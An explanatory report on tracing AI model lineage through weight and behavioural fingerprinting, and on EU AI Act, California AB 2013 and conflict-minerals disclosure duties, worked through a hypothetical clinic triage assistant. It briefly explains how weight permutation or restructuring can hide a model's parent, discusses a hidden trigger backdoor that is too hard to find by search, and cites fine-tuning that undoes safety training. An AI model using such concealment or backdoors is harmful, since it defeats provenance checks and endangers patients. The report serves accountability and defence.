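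An accuracy of 96.4% means the kit made four errors. The published precision fits 52 correct matches out of 53, so the kit apparently missed three of the 55 related pairs and wrongly matched one of the 56 unrelated pairs. That makes recall 94.5%, a tenth of a point below the published figure. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes to a model, such as shrinking it from 12 layers to 4 or rebuilding its vocabulary. Such changes would explain the misses, but it is harder to see how they explain the false match.

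One false match in 56 is a rate of 1.8%, which sounds low until a firm scans a model against the whole database. At that rate, 150 comparisons would produce about three false matches. The true rate could also be a good deal higher, because 56 pairs is a small sample. If *p* is the chance of a false match, the chance of seeing one or none in 56 comparisons is

(1 − *p*)^56 + 56*p*(1 − *p*)^55

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.082. The test therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95% level, a false-match rate of about 8%, or 12 false matches in 150 comparisons. Even with no false matches among the 56 unrelated pairs, it could not have ruled out a rate of about 5%, or eight false matches in 150.

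These figures are rough. They may overstate the number of false matches, because a scan skips base models of a very different size and so makes fewer than 150 comparisons, and because Cisco deliberately included unrelated pairs that are easy to confuse. But Cisco also used the same 111 pairs to decide how much weight each signal should get, so the kit may do worse on other models. Ranking the matches helps distinguish true parents from false ones, since a true parent usually scores close to 1 and would rank first. A model trained from scratch, however, has no true parent to rank above the false ones, and its developer has the most to lose from an accusation of copying.

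Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make, so modelDNA reports a result as inconclusive when the estimated probability of descent is between 0.5 and 0.9. In their test, it picked the right parent for all 13 models that had one in the comparison set and made no false match among 107 unrelated pairs. By the same reasoning as above, the false-match rate could plausibly be as high as just under 3%, which would mean about one false match in a scan of the tool's 37 base models. The 107 pairs reuse the same few models, though, so they are weaker evidence than 107 separate tests.

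Bin Adil and Aamir built the tool partly in response to a dispute in July 2025. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the same layer-by-layer measurement in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models score roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. The group's analysis then disappeared from the web, so nobody neutral could repeat it. On the Hugging Face page for its fingerprint database, Cisco tells users not to treat similarity scores as legal proof of lineage.

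### Ancestry that leaves no trace in the weights

Distillation is the largest gap in what weight comparison can detect. A student model need not contain any of its teacher's weights, so comparing the two files cannot reveal the relationship, even though Cisco's definition of lineage includes it.

Restructuring a model can also hide its parent. SOLAR-10.7B's developers extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and modelDNA found no match. Someone who wants to conceal a model's origin can also rearrange its weights so that they no longer line up with the parent's, without changing the model's answers. One of modelDNA's four signals still works after this rearrangement, but Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim that the tool would catch someone willing to retrain the model.

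Merges are easier, provided the tester already suspects the right parents. A merged model's weights are approximately a weighted sum of its parents' weights, so an ordinary least-squares fit can estimate the proportions. For Monarch-7B, whose publisher gives the recipe as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 of three parents, modelDNA estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. If the true parents aren't among the candidates, the fit still produces proportions, but they don't describe the recipe.

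### Nemotron and Qwen

Some tests examine a model's behavior instead of its weights. The firm VAIL feeds every model the same input tokens and records the logits, the raw scores the model gives each possible next token. From these it computes a linear approximation of how the model turns input into output. The model's fingerprint is a list of the sizes of this approximation's eigenvalues, which describe how strongly it stretches or shrinks its input in different directions. Comparing two fingerprints gives a similarity score between 0 and 1.

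Chang and colleagues used both Cisco's weight signals and VAIL's fingerprints to study NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA documents which base model each one started from, so the researchers could check whether the fingerprints agreed with that documentation. Cisco's catalogue held 184 models and VAIL's held 1,159.

For each Nemotron model, the researchers ranked the other models in the catalogue by similarity to it and kept the nearest neighbours, 15 in Cisco's catalogue and 100 in VAIL's (between 8% and 9% of the models in each). They calculated the share of these neighbours that were Qwen models, averaged it over a group of Nemotron models, and divided the average by Qwen's share of the whole catalogue. The result, called enrichment, is 1 if Qwen models appear among the neighbours as often as expected by chance.

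| | Cisco's weight signals | VAIL's behavioural fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |
| Average share near Nemotron models from Qwen weights | 20.9% (range 7–33%) | 28.1% (range 0–54%) |
| Average share near Nemotron models from NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% (range 7–33%) | 20.4% (range 1–38%) |
| Average share near Nemotron models from Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% (range 0–18%) |

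Models that started from Qwen had an enrichment of 1.74 with Cisco's method (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.02) and 1.89 with VAIL's (1.53 to 2.24). Google's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, had enrichments of 0.81 and 1.00, and Meta's were lower.

The researchers also tested their prediction that models from Qwen weights would have the most Qwen neighbours, followed by those from NVIDIA's own weights and then those from Llama. They used the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which counts how many pairs of models from different groups are in the predicted order, with ties counting as half. The count was 347 out of a possible 384 in Cisco's data and 480 out of 603 in VAIL's. The researchers then shuffled the models among the groups 100,000 times. No shuffle of Cisco's data and only one of VAIL's produced a count as high as the real one. The result is very unlikely to be chance, although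 several Nemotron models are variants of one another and so are not really independent evidence.

The ranges matter more to a buyer than the averages. With Cisco's signals, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% both among models that started from Qwen and among models that started from NVIDIA's own weights. With VAIL's signals, at least one known descendant of Qwen had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours. The study shows that ancestry can be detected across a group of models, but the clinic's vendor could not use a neighbourhood share to determine where its own model came from. It would need to compare the model directly with a suspected parent.

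Chang and colleagues caution that two models may resemble each other because of shared weights, shared data, a shared teacher or similar training goals. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to write training text, which might explain why VAIL's method finds some similarity to Qwen even in the Nemotron models built from NVIDIA's own weights, while Cisco's does not. The researchers mention that possibility but cannot separate it from differences between the two catalogues. They add that their study cannot show whether a particular flaw passed from parent to child, or who still has access to a model in use. Cisco would accept a claim of descent only with official documentation, a detailed comparison of the model files or an authoritative outside analysis. It suggests that buyers ask vendors about base models, major datasets and distillation teachers, and use fingerprints if the answers are incomplete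 or inconsistent.

### Testing a model from outside

The clinic can't use either method, because it has neither the weights nor the logits. Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, examined what an outsider can learn from an online service that returns a log-probability with each token of its answer, which indicates the probability the model assigned to that token. Across 182 model variants in six families, their score separated descendants of a known model from similar models that were not descendants, with an AUROC between 0.85 and 1.00. (AUROC is the chance that a true descendant scores higher than a non-descendant, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The score could not identify which descendant was running, and a system prompt written to defeat the test succeeded. Without log-probabilities, the method failed completely. Kim and Lee recommend using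 such evidence to decide what to investigate, not for enforcement.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) considers a user with similar access who wants to recover a whole family tree before adopting a public model. The method assumes that the user knows which tasks the models' makers might have trained them on. The paper leaves the case where the user doesn't know this for later work.

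Models favour certain answers to trivial questions, and the pattern can identify them. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, showed this by repeatedly asking models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages. One service that sold a company's own branded flagship model gave answers that Bruckner could not distinguish from those of an open-weight Qwen model. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, detected similar traces in ordinary text, even in distilled or lightly adapted models, though the traces faded when the researchers altered the wording.

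These tests need a model that will answer the tester's questions, but the clinic's assistant may respond to everything with an urgency rating. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of fingerprinting, lists system prompts, safety filters and random variation in a model's answers among the factors that disturb behavioural tests. The clinic has no control over the system prompt or the safety filters.

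Behavioural tests also have trouble distinguishing a model's parent from a model that shares its training data. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 models 250 prompts such as "The capital of France is" and compared each model's 20 most likely next tokens. They scored each pair of models by the overlap between their lists, corrected for tokens that turn up whatever the prompt. Fine-tunes scored an average of 0.33 against their base models, and pairs with no documented relationship scored 0.17. Models trained separately on identical data, with no shared weights, scored 0.35. The averages for fine-tunes and for models trained on identical data each come from only three pairs, but larger comparisons with models from other organisations supported the effect of shared data. When Wu and colleagues tried to find the parents of five distilled models whose starting weights were public,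 the correct parent was always among the top two candidates but ranked first only once.

### Why the weights do not list the training data

Nobody can recover a list of training documents from a model's weights, because training doesn't store documents one by one. Each example changes many weights by a tiny amount, and the next example changes the same weights again. The file is also much too small to hold all the training text. If the clinic's base model has 8 billion weights and each takes up two bytes, the file is 16 gigabytes. Ten trillion tokens of training text, a plausible amount, would take up around 40 terabytes, or 2,500 times as much. The model may be able to repeat some passages, but a tester who fails to extract a passage has not shown that it was absent from the training data.

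Membership tests estimate whether a particular text or dataset was part of the training data. The tester must already have the text. If the vendor suspected that the team had copied its dosage figures from a certain web forum, it could test posts from that forum, though the result could be wrong. It could not get the model to list sources the vendor had never thought of.

A fingerprint of the data itself is much more reliable, but someone with access to the data must make it. *Datasig* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, turns a dataset into a signature of 400 hashes. The share of hashes that two signatures have in common approximates the proportion of items that the two datasets share, with a typical error of at most 2.5 percentage points, and nobody has to reveal the data. The team could publish a signature of its medical questions. Correcting a handful of wrong dosages among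 40,000 items would hardly change the signature, so it would help show which dataset the team used but not whether the dataset was any good.

Having the complete dataset isn't enough to establish that the data is safe either. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning it acts against its developer's intentions.

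### Predicting what publishers left out

Some missing information may be recoverable from the other files on a model's page. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) trained software to predict five missing fields: the licence, the way the publisher derived the model from its parent, its task, its type and the software used to train it. The predictor uses the names of the settings in the configuration file and the tags on the page. These are useful because people who adapt a model tend to remove general settings and add ones specific to their task. Across a dataset of 317,133 language models, it predicted the model's type with 97.7% accuracy and its task with 91.3% accuracy.

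Ajibode and colleagues then filled in missing licences and derivation methods for 167,089 models. This let them trace the derivation steps of 131,788 chains, up from 31,795, and showed that fine-tuning was much more common than it appeared from publishers' labels. The proportion of licence patterns with a conflict rose only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%.

This helps people see the hub as a whole, and a hub could use it to suggest entries when somebody uploads a model. It is less useful to a firm checking one model, because a predicted licence grants no permissions and the software learned from labels that publishers had often got wrong. The five fields don't include training datasets. In the clinic's chain, the team had already filled in the licence field with the wrong licence.

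A model's configuration file sometimes reveals its parent by accident. Ajibode and colleagues reproduce the file of a chatbot called rockchatbot, in which the field for the model's original name or location still contains the name of a Microsoft model, DialoGPT-small. A vendor could check for such a name in a minute, but a publisher could delete it just as quickly.

### What each party in the clinic's chain could discover

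| | The ban on medical use | The wrong dosages | The hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Yes, if the vendor tells it which base model is underneath | Yes, if a pharmacist questions the assistant | No |
| Vendor | Yes, from the base model's page | Yes, with a pharmacist, or by getting the data from the team | Very unlikely |
| Team | Yes, from the base model's page | Yes, by checking its own data | Very unlikely |
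| Base developer | Already knows of the ban, and can search the hub for models that name its own as their parent | Only if it looks at the fine-tune | Possibly, since it has the training data |

Fingerprinting helps little with the ban, because the team named the base model honestly. If the team had left the name out, the vendor could have scanned the fine-tune in a few minutes and would probably have found the base model, provided it was in the database. Fingerprinting doesn't help with the dosages, which a pharmacist would have to check. The team, the vendor and the clinic could each have hired one.

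Nobody downstream is likely to find the hidden behaviour by trial and error. If the model recognises 100,000 tokens and the trigger is three tokens long, there are 10^15 possible triggers, and testing a million a second would take more than 30 years. A fingerprint would not expose it either, since it can't distinguish a fine-tune that has inherited the trigger from any other descendant of the same base. Lineage becomes useful once somebody else has found the trigger. If the base developer announced it, any firm with the weights of a suspect model could scan them to see whether the model descends from the affected base, regardless of what is listed on its page, and then try the trigger.

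## What the EU AI Act and California law require

Testing a model cannot recover most of what happened before it reached the hub, so a legislature that wants a record must require someone to keep one at the time. The European Union and California have both done this. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets separate duties for companies that develop models, companies that build products on them, and organisations that use those products. California's much shorter AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

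The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A system is something people can use, such as the triage assistant, and a model is one of its parts. The provider of either is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models* that the model's provider and the system's provider can be different companies, each with its own duties. In the clinic's chain, the base developer provides a model, the vendor provides a system and the clinic is a deployer, but the team in the middle is harder to classify.

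### What a model's provider must write down

The act's main provenance duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and if training it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. That is roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion weights on a large dataset.

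Article 53 of the act gives these providers four duties. They must keep technical documentation, with the contents listed in Annex XI, and give it to the authorities on request. They must give a shorter set of information, listed in Annex XII, to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. They must also publish a summary of the content they trained the model on, following a template that the Commission issued with an *Explanatory notice*.

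| Fact | Authorities, on request | Companies building on the model | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence and acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training data | Type, provenance, number of data points, and how the provider obtained and selected it | Type, provenance and curation | A summary of the sources |
| Checks for unsuitable sources and bias | Yes | No | No |
| Computing power used in training | Yes | No | No |
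| Parent model | Not listed | Not listed | Yes, if the provider modified another general-purpose model |

Neither annex lists the parent model as required information. However, Annex XI requires a description of the training process, and a developer would find it hard to describe a fine-tune's training honestly without naming the model it started from. Downstream companies are entitled to less information than the authorities, and the model provider can withhold trade secrets as long as it supplies the minimum in Annex XII. Only providers of AI systems have this entitlement, so the vendor could rely on it but the clinic, which doesn't build AI systems, could not.

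The public summary is meant mainly for copyright holders. According to the Commission's FAQ, it describes the public and private datasets, lists all the large public ones and covers the removal of illegal content. A newspaper could use it to judge whether a developer had probably trained on its articles, but it would not help a pharmacist check the accuracy of the medical text.

### The exemption for open-source models

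A provider does not have to provide documentation to the authorities or downstream companies if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and usage information. The licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the Commission adds that the provider must not charge for it. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

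The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those as capable as the most advanced models. The act presumes a model is this capable if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the level at which a model normally counts as general-purpose. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

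Open releases are exempt because they are considered already transparent, but the weights they disclose reveal little about the training data. The exemption removes the more detailed account of that data, leaving only the public summary, which is written for a different purpose.

The clinic's base model may not qualify for the open-source exemption anyway, because Article 53 requires a licence that allows usage and the model's licence forbids medical use. If the ban disqualifies the licence, the base developer must send its documentation, including its acceptable use policy, to companies like the vendor. But a court might accept a narrow safety restriction as compatible with an open licence. The stricter reading would give a developer who wanted to avoid the paperwork a reason to drop the ban.

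### When a modifier becomes a provider

The act does not specify how much someone must change a model before they become responsible for it. The Commission addressed this in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model’s generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", according to the guidelines as quoted by PYMNTS, a payments news site. The Commission presumes such a change if the modification used more than a third as much computing power as training the original model.

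The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025) that the threshold applies only to parties other than the original developer, because the developer's own later changes count as part of the same model's lifecycle. A modifier above the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data, and the original provider remains responsible for the rest.

A modifier may not know how much computing power the original developer used, because Annex XI requires the developer to record the figure for the authorities but Annex XII does not require it to tell companies downstream. If the modifier cannot be expected to know or estimate the figure, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu,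 gives the threshold as a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not.

The clinic's chain shows how this works in practice. A common estimate of training compute is

FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens processed)

because each token costs about two operations per weight when the model makes its prediction and about four more when training corrects it. Suppose that the base model has 8 billion weights and that its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. Training then took 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so the model counts as general-purpose and falls well short of systemic risk. A third of that is 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

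The team trained on 40,000 questions and answers. If each was 500 tokens long and the team went through them three times, the model processed 60 million tokens, which took about 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP. The team would need to use more than 55,000 times as much compute to reach the threshold. The table compares this with other changes to the same model.

| Change to the base model | FLOP | Share of the original | Above the threshold if the original figure is known (1.6 × 10^23) | Above the fallback threshold (3.3 × 10^22) |
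|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging it with another model | None for training | 0% | No | No |
| The team's fine-tune | 2.9 × 10^18 | 0.0006% | No | No |
| Training on 1 trillion more tokens | 4.8 × 10^22 | 10% | No | Yes |
| Training on 4 trillion more tokens | 1.9 × 10^23 | 40% | Yes | Yes |

A company that trained the model on another trillion tokens would therefore be a provider only if it could not find out the original training compute. The fallback threshold is generally stricter than the true one. A model normally has to exceed 10^23 FLOP to be general-purpose, so a third of 10^23 is about the lowest the true threshold could be. A modifier gains nothing by staying ignorant, which is unusual among the rules that govern these chains.

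A small amount of fine-tuning can still change a model's behavior a great deal. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, undid its safety training. The clinic's team used 4,000 times as many examples. Its model gives wrong advice about medicines because of what was in those examples, not because of how much computing power the fine-tuning used.

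Cursor's Composer 2 probably exceeds the threshold. Cursor estimates that the base model accounted for a quarter of the total compute, which implies that Cursor's own training used about three times as much as the original. If Cursor counted training compute as the guidelines do, and offers the model in the EU, the Commission would presume that Cursor is the provider of a modified model and must document what it changed.

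A company can also become a model's provider without changing the model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, if a developer outside the EU explicitly excludes use there, the provider's duties fall on whoever builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU. If the base model's licence had excluded Europe as well as medicine, the vendor might have to document 10 trillion tokens of text it had never seen.

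### Duties on the finished system

Most of the act's requirements for AI systems apply only to those it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including triage of emergency patients. A system can also be high-risk because it falls under one of the product safety laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices. The triage assistant could fall under either annex, depending on exactly what the vendor sells it for.

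The vendor sells the assistant under its own name and so is its provider. Under Article 25, another party takes over as the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A clinic that put its own logo on the assistant would become the provider, although a contract could still assign the provider's work to the vendor. A clinic would also become the provider if it bought a general-purpose chatbot and used it to triage patients.

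The original provider must then help the new one by supplying technical documentation, reporting known limitations and failure modes, and allowing access for testing. It is exempt if it clearly specifies in advance that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Chatbot companies can do that with a sentence in their terms of service, and a clinic that ignored the sentence would take on a provider's duties without the information the original provider would otherwise have to share.

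Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a component, and the current wording expressly includes AI models. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the act. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

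Suppliers of open-source components need no written agreement unless the component is a general-purpose model. An open-weight base developer may therefore be exempt from preparing documentation for downstream companies but still have to agree in writing with one of them about what information that company needs. The vendor downloaded its model from a hub and has never been in touch with the base developer. It could at least write to the team that fine-tuned the model, since the fine-tune probably still counts as general-purpose.

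A separate provision, Article 10 of the act, might require the vendor to check the dosage data. A company that develops a high-risk system using model training must use data that meets quality criteria, which cover the data's origin and require it to be as free of errors as possible. For systems developed without training a model, the criteria apply only to testing data. The vendor did no training, but its system depends on a model that two others trained. If Article 10 extends to their data, the vendor has to know where the dosage figures came from. If it doesn't, a company can avoid the duty by using someone else's fine-tuned model instead of fine-tuning one itself.

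Article 26 sets out the clinic's duties. It must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the assistant, monitor how it works, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the clinic has reason to think the assistant is dangerous, it must stop using it and inform the vendor and the authorities. The article doesn't require the clinic to ask what went into the model. A clinic that noticed a run of bad dosage advice would have to report it, which makes the deployer a source of information about faults even if it doesn't know the cause.

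### Which duties apply in December 2026

Articles 25 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards for companies were late and many countries had not set up their authorities. The EU adopted the change as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the regulation did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

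| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 53, for models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Article 53, for older models | 2 August 2027 |
| Articles 10, 25 and 26, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 10, 25 and 26, for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

On 6 December 2026, only the base developer, not the vendor or the clinic, can have provenance duties under the AI Act. It has them if it released the model after 2 August 2025 or has released a new one since.

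A high-risk system already on the market when the EU AI Act's rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the vendor can go on selling new copies of it. If a vendor starts selling an AI assistant in 2026 and leaves the design alone, Article 25 will not require it to obtain an agreement from anyone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so this deadline would apply to an assistant intended for a public hospital. The Omnibus also directs the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product laws protect people well enough to limit the AI Act's requirements. The Commission may limit Article 25 in this way, and medical devices could be among the products that benefit.

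The amendments did strengthen Article 25 in one respect. Failing to cooperate with a new provider, or to make the written agreement, can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

For four months, the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models, but it appears not to have used it yet. During the first year, the AI Office offered to work with companies that had signed its code of practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, and treated those that had not finished complying as acting in good faith. The guidelines for those who modify models are also not binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

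### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. According to *Trade Secrets 2026*, a guide for lawyers by Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, it requires developers of generative AI that is "publicly available to Californians for use" to post documentation about their training data on their websites. This includes the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, whether collection is continuing, and whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

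Under the statute, anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use is a developer. A modification is substantial if it materially changes what the system does or how well it does it, and the definition mentions fine-tuning. The statute sets no minimum amount of computing power. If the fine-tune on the hub counts as a system available to Californians, the clinic's team must post a summary of its medical questions and answers. The AI Act would not require that summary unless the team had used tens of thousands of times as much computing power in training.

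The summary could still be of little use to the vendor, because AB 2013 requires only a high-level description. The team might correctly state that some of its data came from public web forums without mentioning that nobody had checked the dosages, though the mention of forums would be enough to prompt a careful buyer to ask whether anyone had. The statute does not require developers to name the parent model or pass on its licence terms. It also sets no penalty, which probably leaves enforcement to California's general law on unfair business practices.

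xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. It argued that its choice of datasets is a trade secret, "valuable precisely because they are not public" in the words of the complaint that Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), from an association of privacy professionals, lists claims under three amendments to the US Constitution. The First protects companies from some kinds of compelled speech, the Fifth from uncompensated seizure of property, and the Fourteenth from state laws that deny due process.

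On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator*, by lawyers at Jones Walker, stresses that he did not rule that the law is constitutional. Developers have to comply in the meantime.

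xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" in a brief that Moreno (2026) describes in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied that the law regulates only commercial speech, because it requires facts that help customers choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Courts give governments more room to regulate speech of that kind. The same dispute arose over a US rule on conflict minerals, with a partial victory for the companies.

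The court was still receiving briefs in late July. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed one supporting disclosure, and explains on its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page that the public needs more information about how large companies build these systems. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, also supports California in its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). If xAI wins on free-speech grounds, other American states would find it harder to pass similar laws. A win on trade secrets might matter less for a team like the clinic's, which would probably have few secrets to protect.

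### Who in the clinic's chain must know what

Suppose the clinic is in Europe, Californians can also use the team's model, and the base developer released its own model in 2026.

| Fact | AI Act, December 2026 | AI Act, once the high-risk rules apply | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ban on medical use | The base developer must tell companies building on its model, unless the open-source exemption applies | The vendor may also learn of it through a written agreement | Nobody |
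| The name of the base model | Nobody | Probably the vendor, to make the agreements it needs | Nobody |
| Whether another model wrote some of the base model's training text | The base developer must cover it in the public summary | As now | The base developer must disclose whether it used synthetic data |
| The sources of the team's medical data | Nobody | Possibly the vendor, under Article 10 | The team |
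| The errors in the dosage figures | Nobody | Possibly the vendor, under Article 10 | Nobody |
| The hidden behaviour | Nobody | Nobody, unless a supplier already knows of it | Nobody |

The hub does not appear in the table, because none of these provisions requires it to check what publishers declare.

The hidden behaviour is the hardest case for this kind of regulation to reach. Article 25 covers failure modes that a supplier knows about, and nobody knows about this one. The base developer would have to do adversarial testing if its model had systemic risk, but it used about a twentieth of the computing power at which the act presumes such risk. Even an adversarial tester would be unlikely to type the trigger phrase. Liability for any injury the behaviour causes will fall under other laws, chiefly the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December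 2026.

The dosage figures are different because the team could easily have checked them. For now, the AI Act does not hold the team responsible for them because its modification was small, which makes the modifier threshold the most important choice in the chain.

### Is computing power the right test?

The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that many European businesses modify existing models and that those making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened". This argument has some force because the hub is so large that a rule making every publisher there a regulated provider, including many students and hobbyists, would be impossible to enforce. A company can also calculate computing power before training starts, but nobody can measure a "significant change" in capabilities until training is over, and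 two testers might then disagree.

Provenance rules are supposed to reveal what went into a model, but computing power only measures the effort spent on training it. A merge can combine three models with undocumented histories without using any training compute. The threshold also rises with the computing power used to train the original model. A company could add 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training to a model that took 10^25, almost seven times what the clinic's entire base model needed, without crossing the threshold. Several companies could also modify a model in turn without any of them crossing it.

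Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that, under the guidelines, the Commission assesses a significant change case by case and the one-third figure creates only a general presumption. A tiny fine-tune could therefore count as one in theory. According to the Commission's FAQ, however, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed a third. The dosage errors would not meet the underlying test anyway, because giving wrong figures for some medicines does not make a model more general or more capable.

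Another defence is that the threshold governs models, while the act deals with dangerous uses through its rules on high-risk systems. On this view, the vendor should answer questions about dosages because it chose to sell the model to clinics. Reed and colleagues observe that the companies that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, yet they prepare it for the setting where harm occurs. If the duty fell on the vendor rather than the team, the vendor would have to get the information from people who had no obligation to keep it. The high-risk rules also do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

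The Commission says a modifier that counts as a provider has to document only its changes and new data, which weakens the argument for such a high threshold. The team could describe its 40,000 questions and answers in an afternoon. The threshold mostly spares modifiers the other burdens of being a provider, such as the copyright policy and the risk of a large fine. A requirement to briefly disclose new training data, without those other burdens, could reasonably apply to much smaller modifications, at least when the modifier offers the model for a purpose such as medicine.

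AB 2013 comes close to this, but its test is vaguer because developers must decide for themselves whether a fine-tune "materially" changes a system, which will often be arguable. Regulators could combine the two approaches by keeping the threshold for full provider status and requiring anyone who publishes a fine-tune for a listed high-risk purpose to name its parent model and the sources of its data. That requirement would have covered the clinic's team, because the team's hub page described the model as medical.

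## Conflict minerals and the duty to ask suppliers

Since 2014, American law has made about a thousand companies a year ask their suppliers about four metals, while neither the AI Act nor AB 2013 yet makes the clinic's vendor ask its suppliers anything. The requirement comes from Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled American financial regulation, and covers tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) were making money from these "conflict minerals", for instance by taxing miners, and Congress wanted to cut off the money. American officials could not police the mines, so Congress put the duty on manufacturers at the other end of the supply chain. Many of them knew as little about the mines as the clinic knows about its base model's training data.

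### The duty, step by step

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the American public, adopted the detailed rule in 2012. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains in *Conflict Minerals* (2024) how the rule works.

The rule applies to a company that lists its shares in New York and pays a factory abroad to assemble its headphones. The company files reports with the SEC, and it has someone manufacture a product that needs one of the four metals, in this case tin for the solder. A small or foreign headphone company has the same duty if it files with the SEC. A private competitor that doesn't file has no such duty, and neither does a shop that only resells headphones.

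The company must then make a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry" to find out whether its metal may have come from the DRC or one of the nine countries that border it, or whether it came from scrap. The rule doesn't prescribe particular steps, but the company must design the inquiry reasonably and carry it out in good faith. According to the SEC, the company can meet this standard by obtaining reasonably reliable statements that name the plants that processed the metal and show that it came from outside those countries or from recycling. The company may rely on such a statement if a recognised industry group has designated the plant conflict-free after an independent audit.

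If the inquiry gives a company reason to believe that its metal may have come from the region and may not be scrap, the company must use a recognised due diligence framework to investigate the metal's source and chain of custody, and whether it benefited armed groups. Nearly all companies use the guidance of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its five steps are to set up management systems, assess supply chain risks, respond to those risks, have independent auditors check smelters and refiners, and report every year.

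The company describes its inquiry on a short form, Form SD, which it files with the SEC and posts on its website. If it had to do due diligence, it attaches a longer conflict minerals report. As written, the SEC's rule also required an independent audit of the due diligence. The auditor had to give an opinion on whether the design of the due diligence fit the framework and whether the company did what it described, but not on whether any of the metal financed a militia. A company could therefore pass the audit without knowing where its tantalum came from, if it had followed the framework and described its search truthfully.

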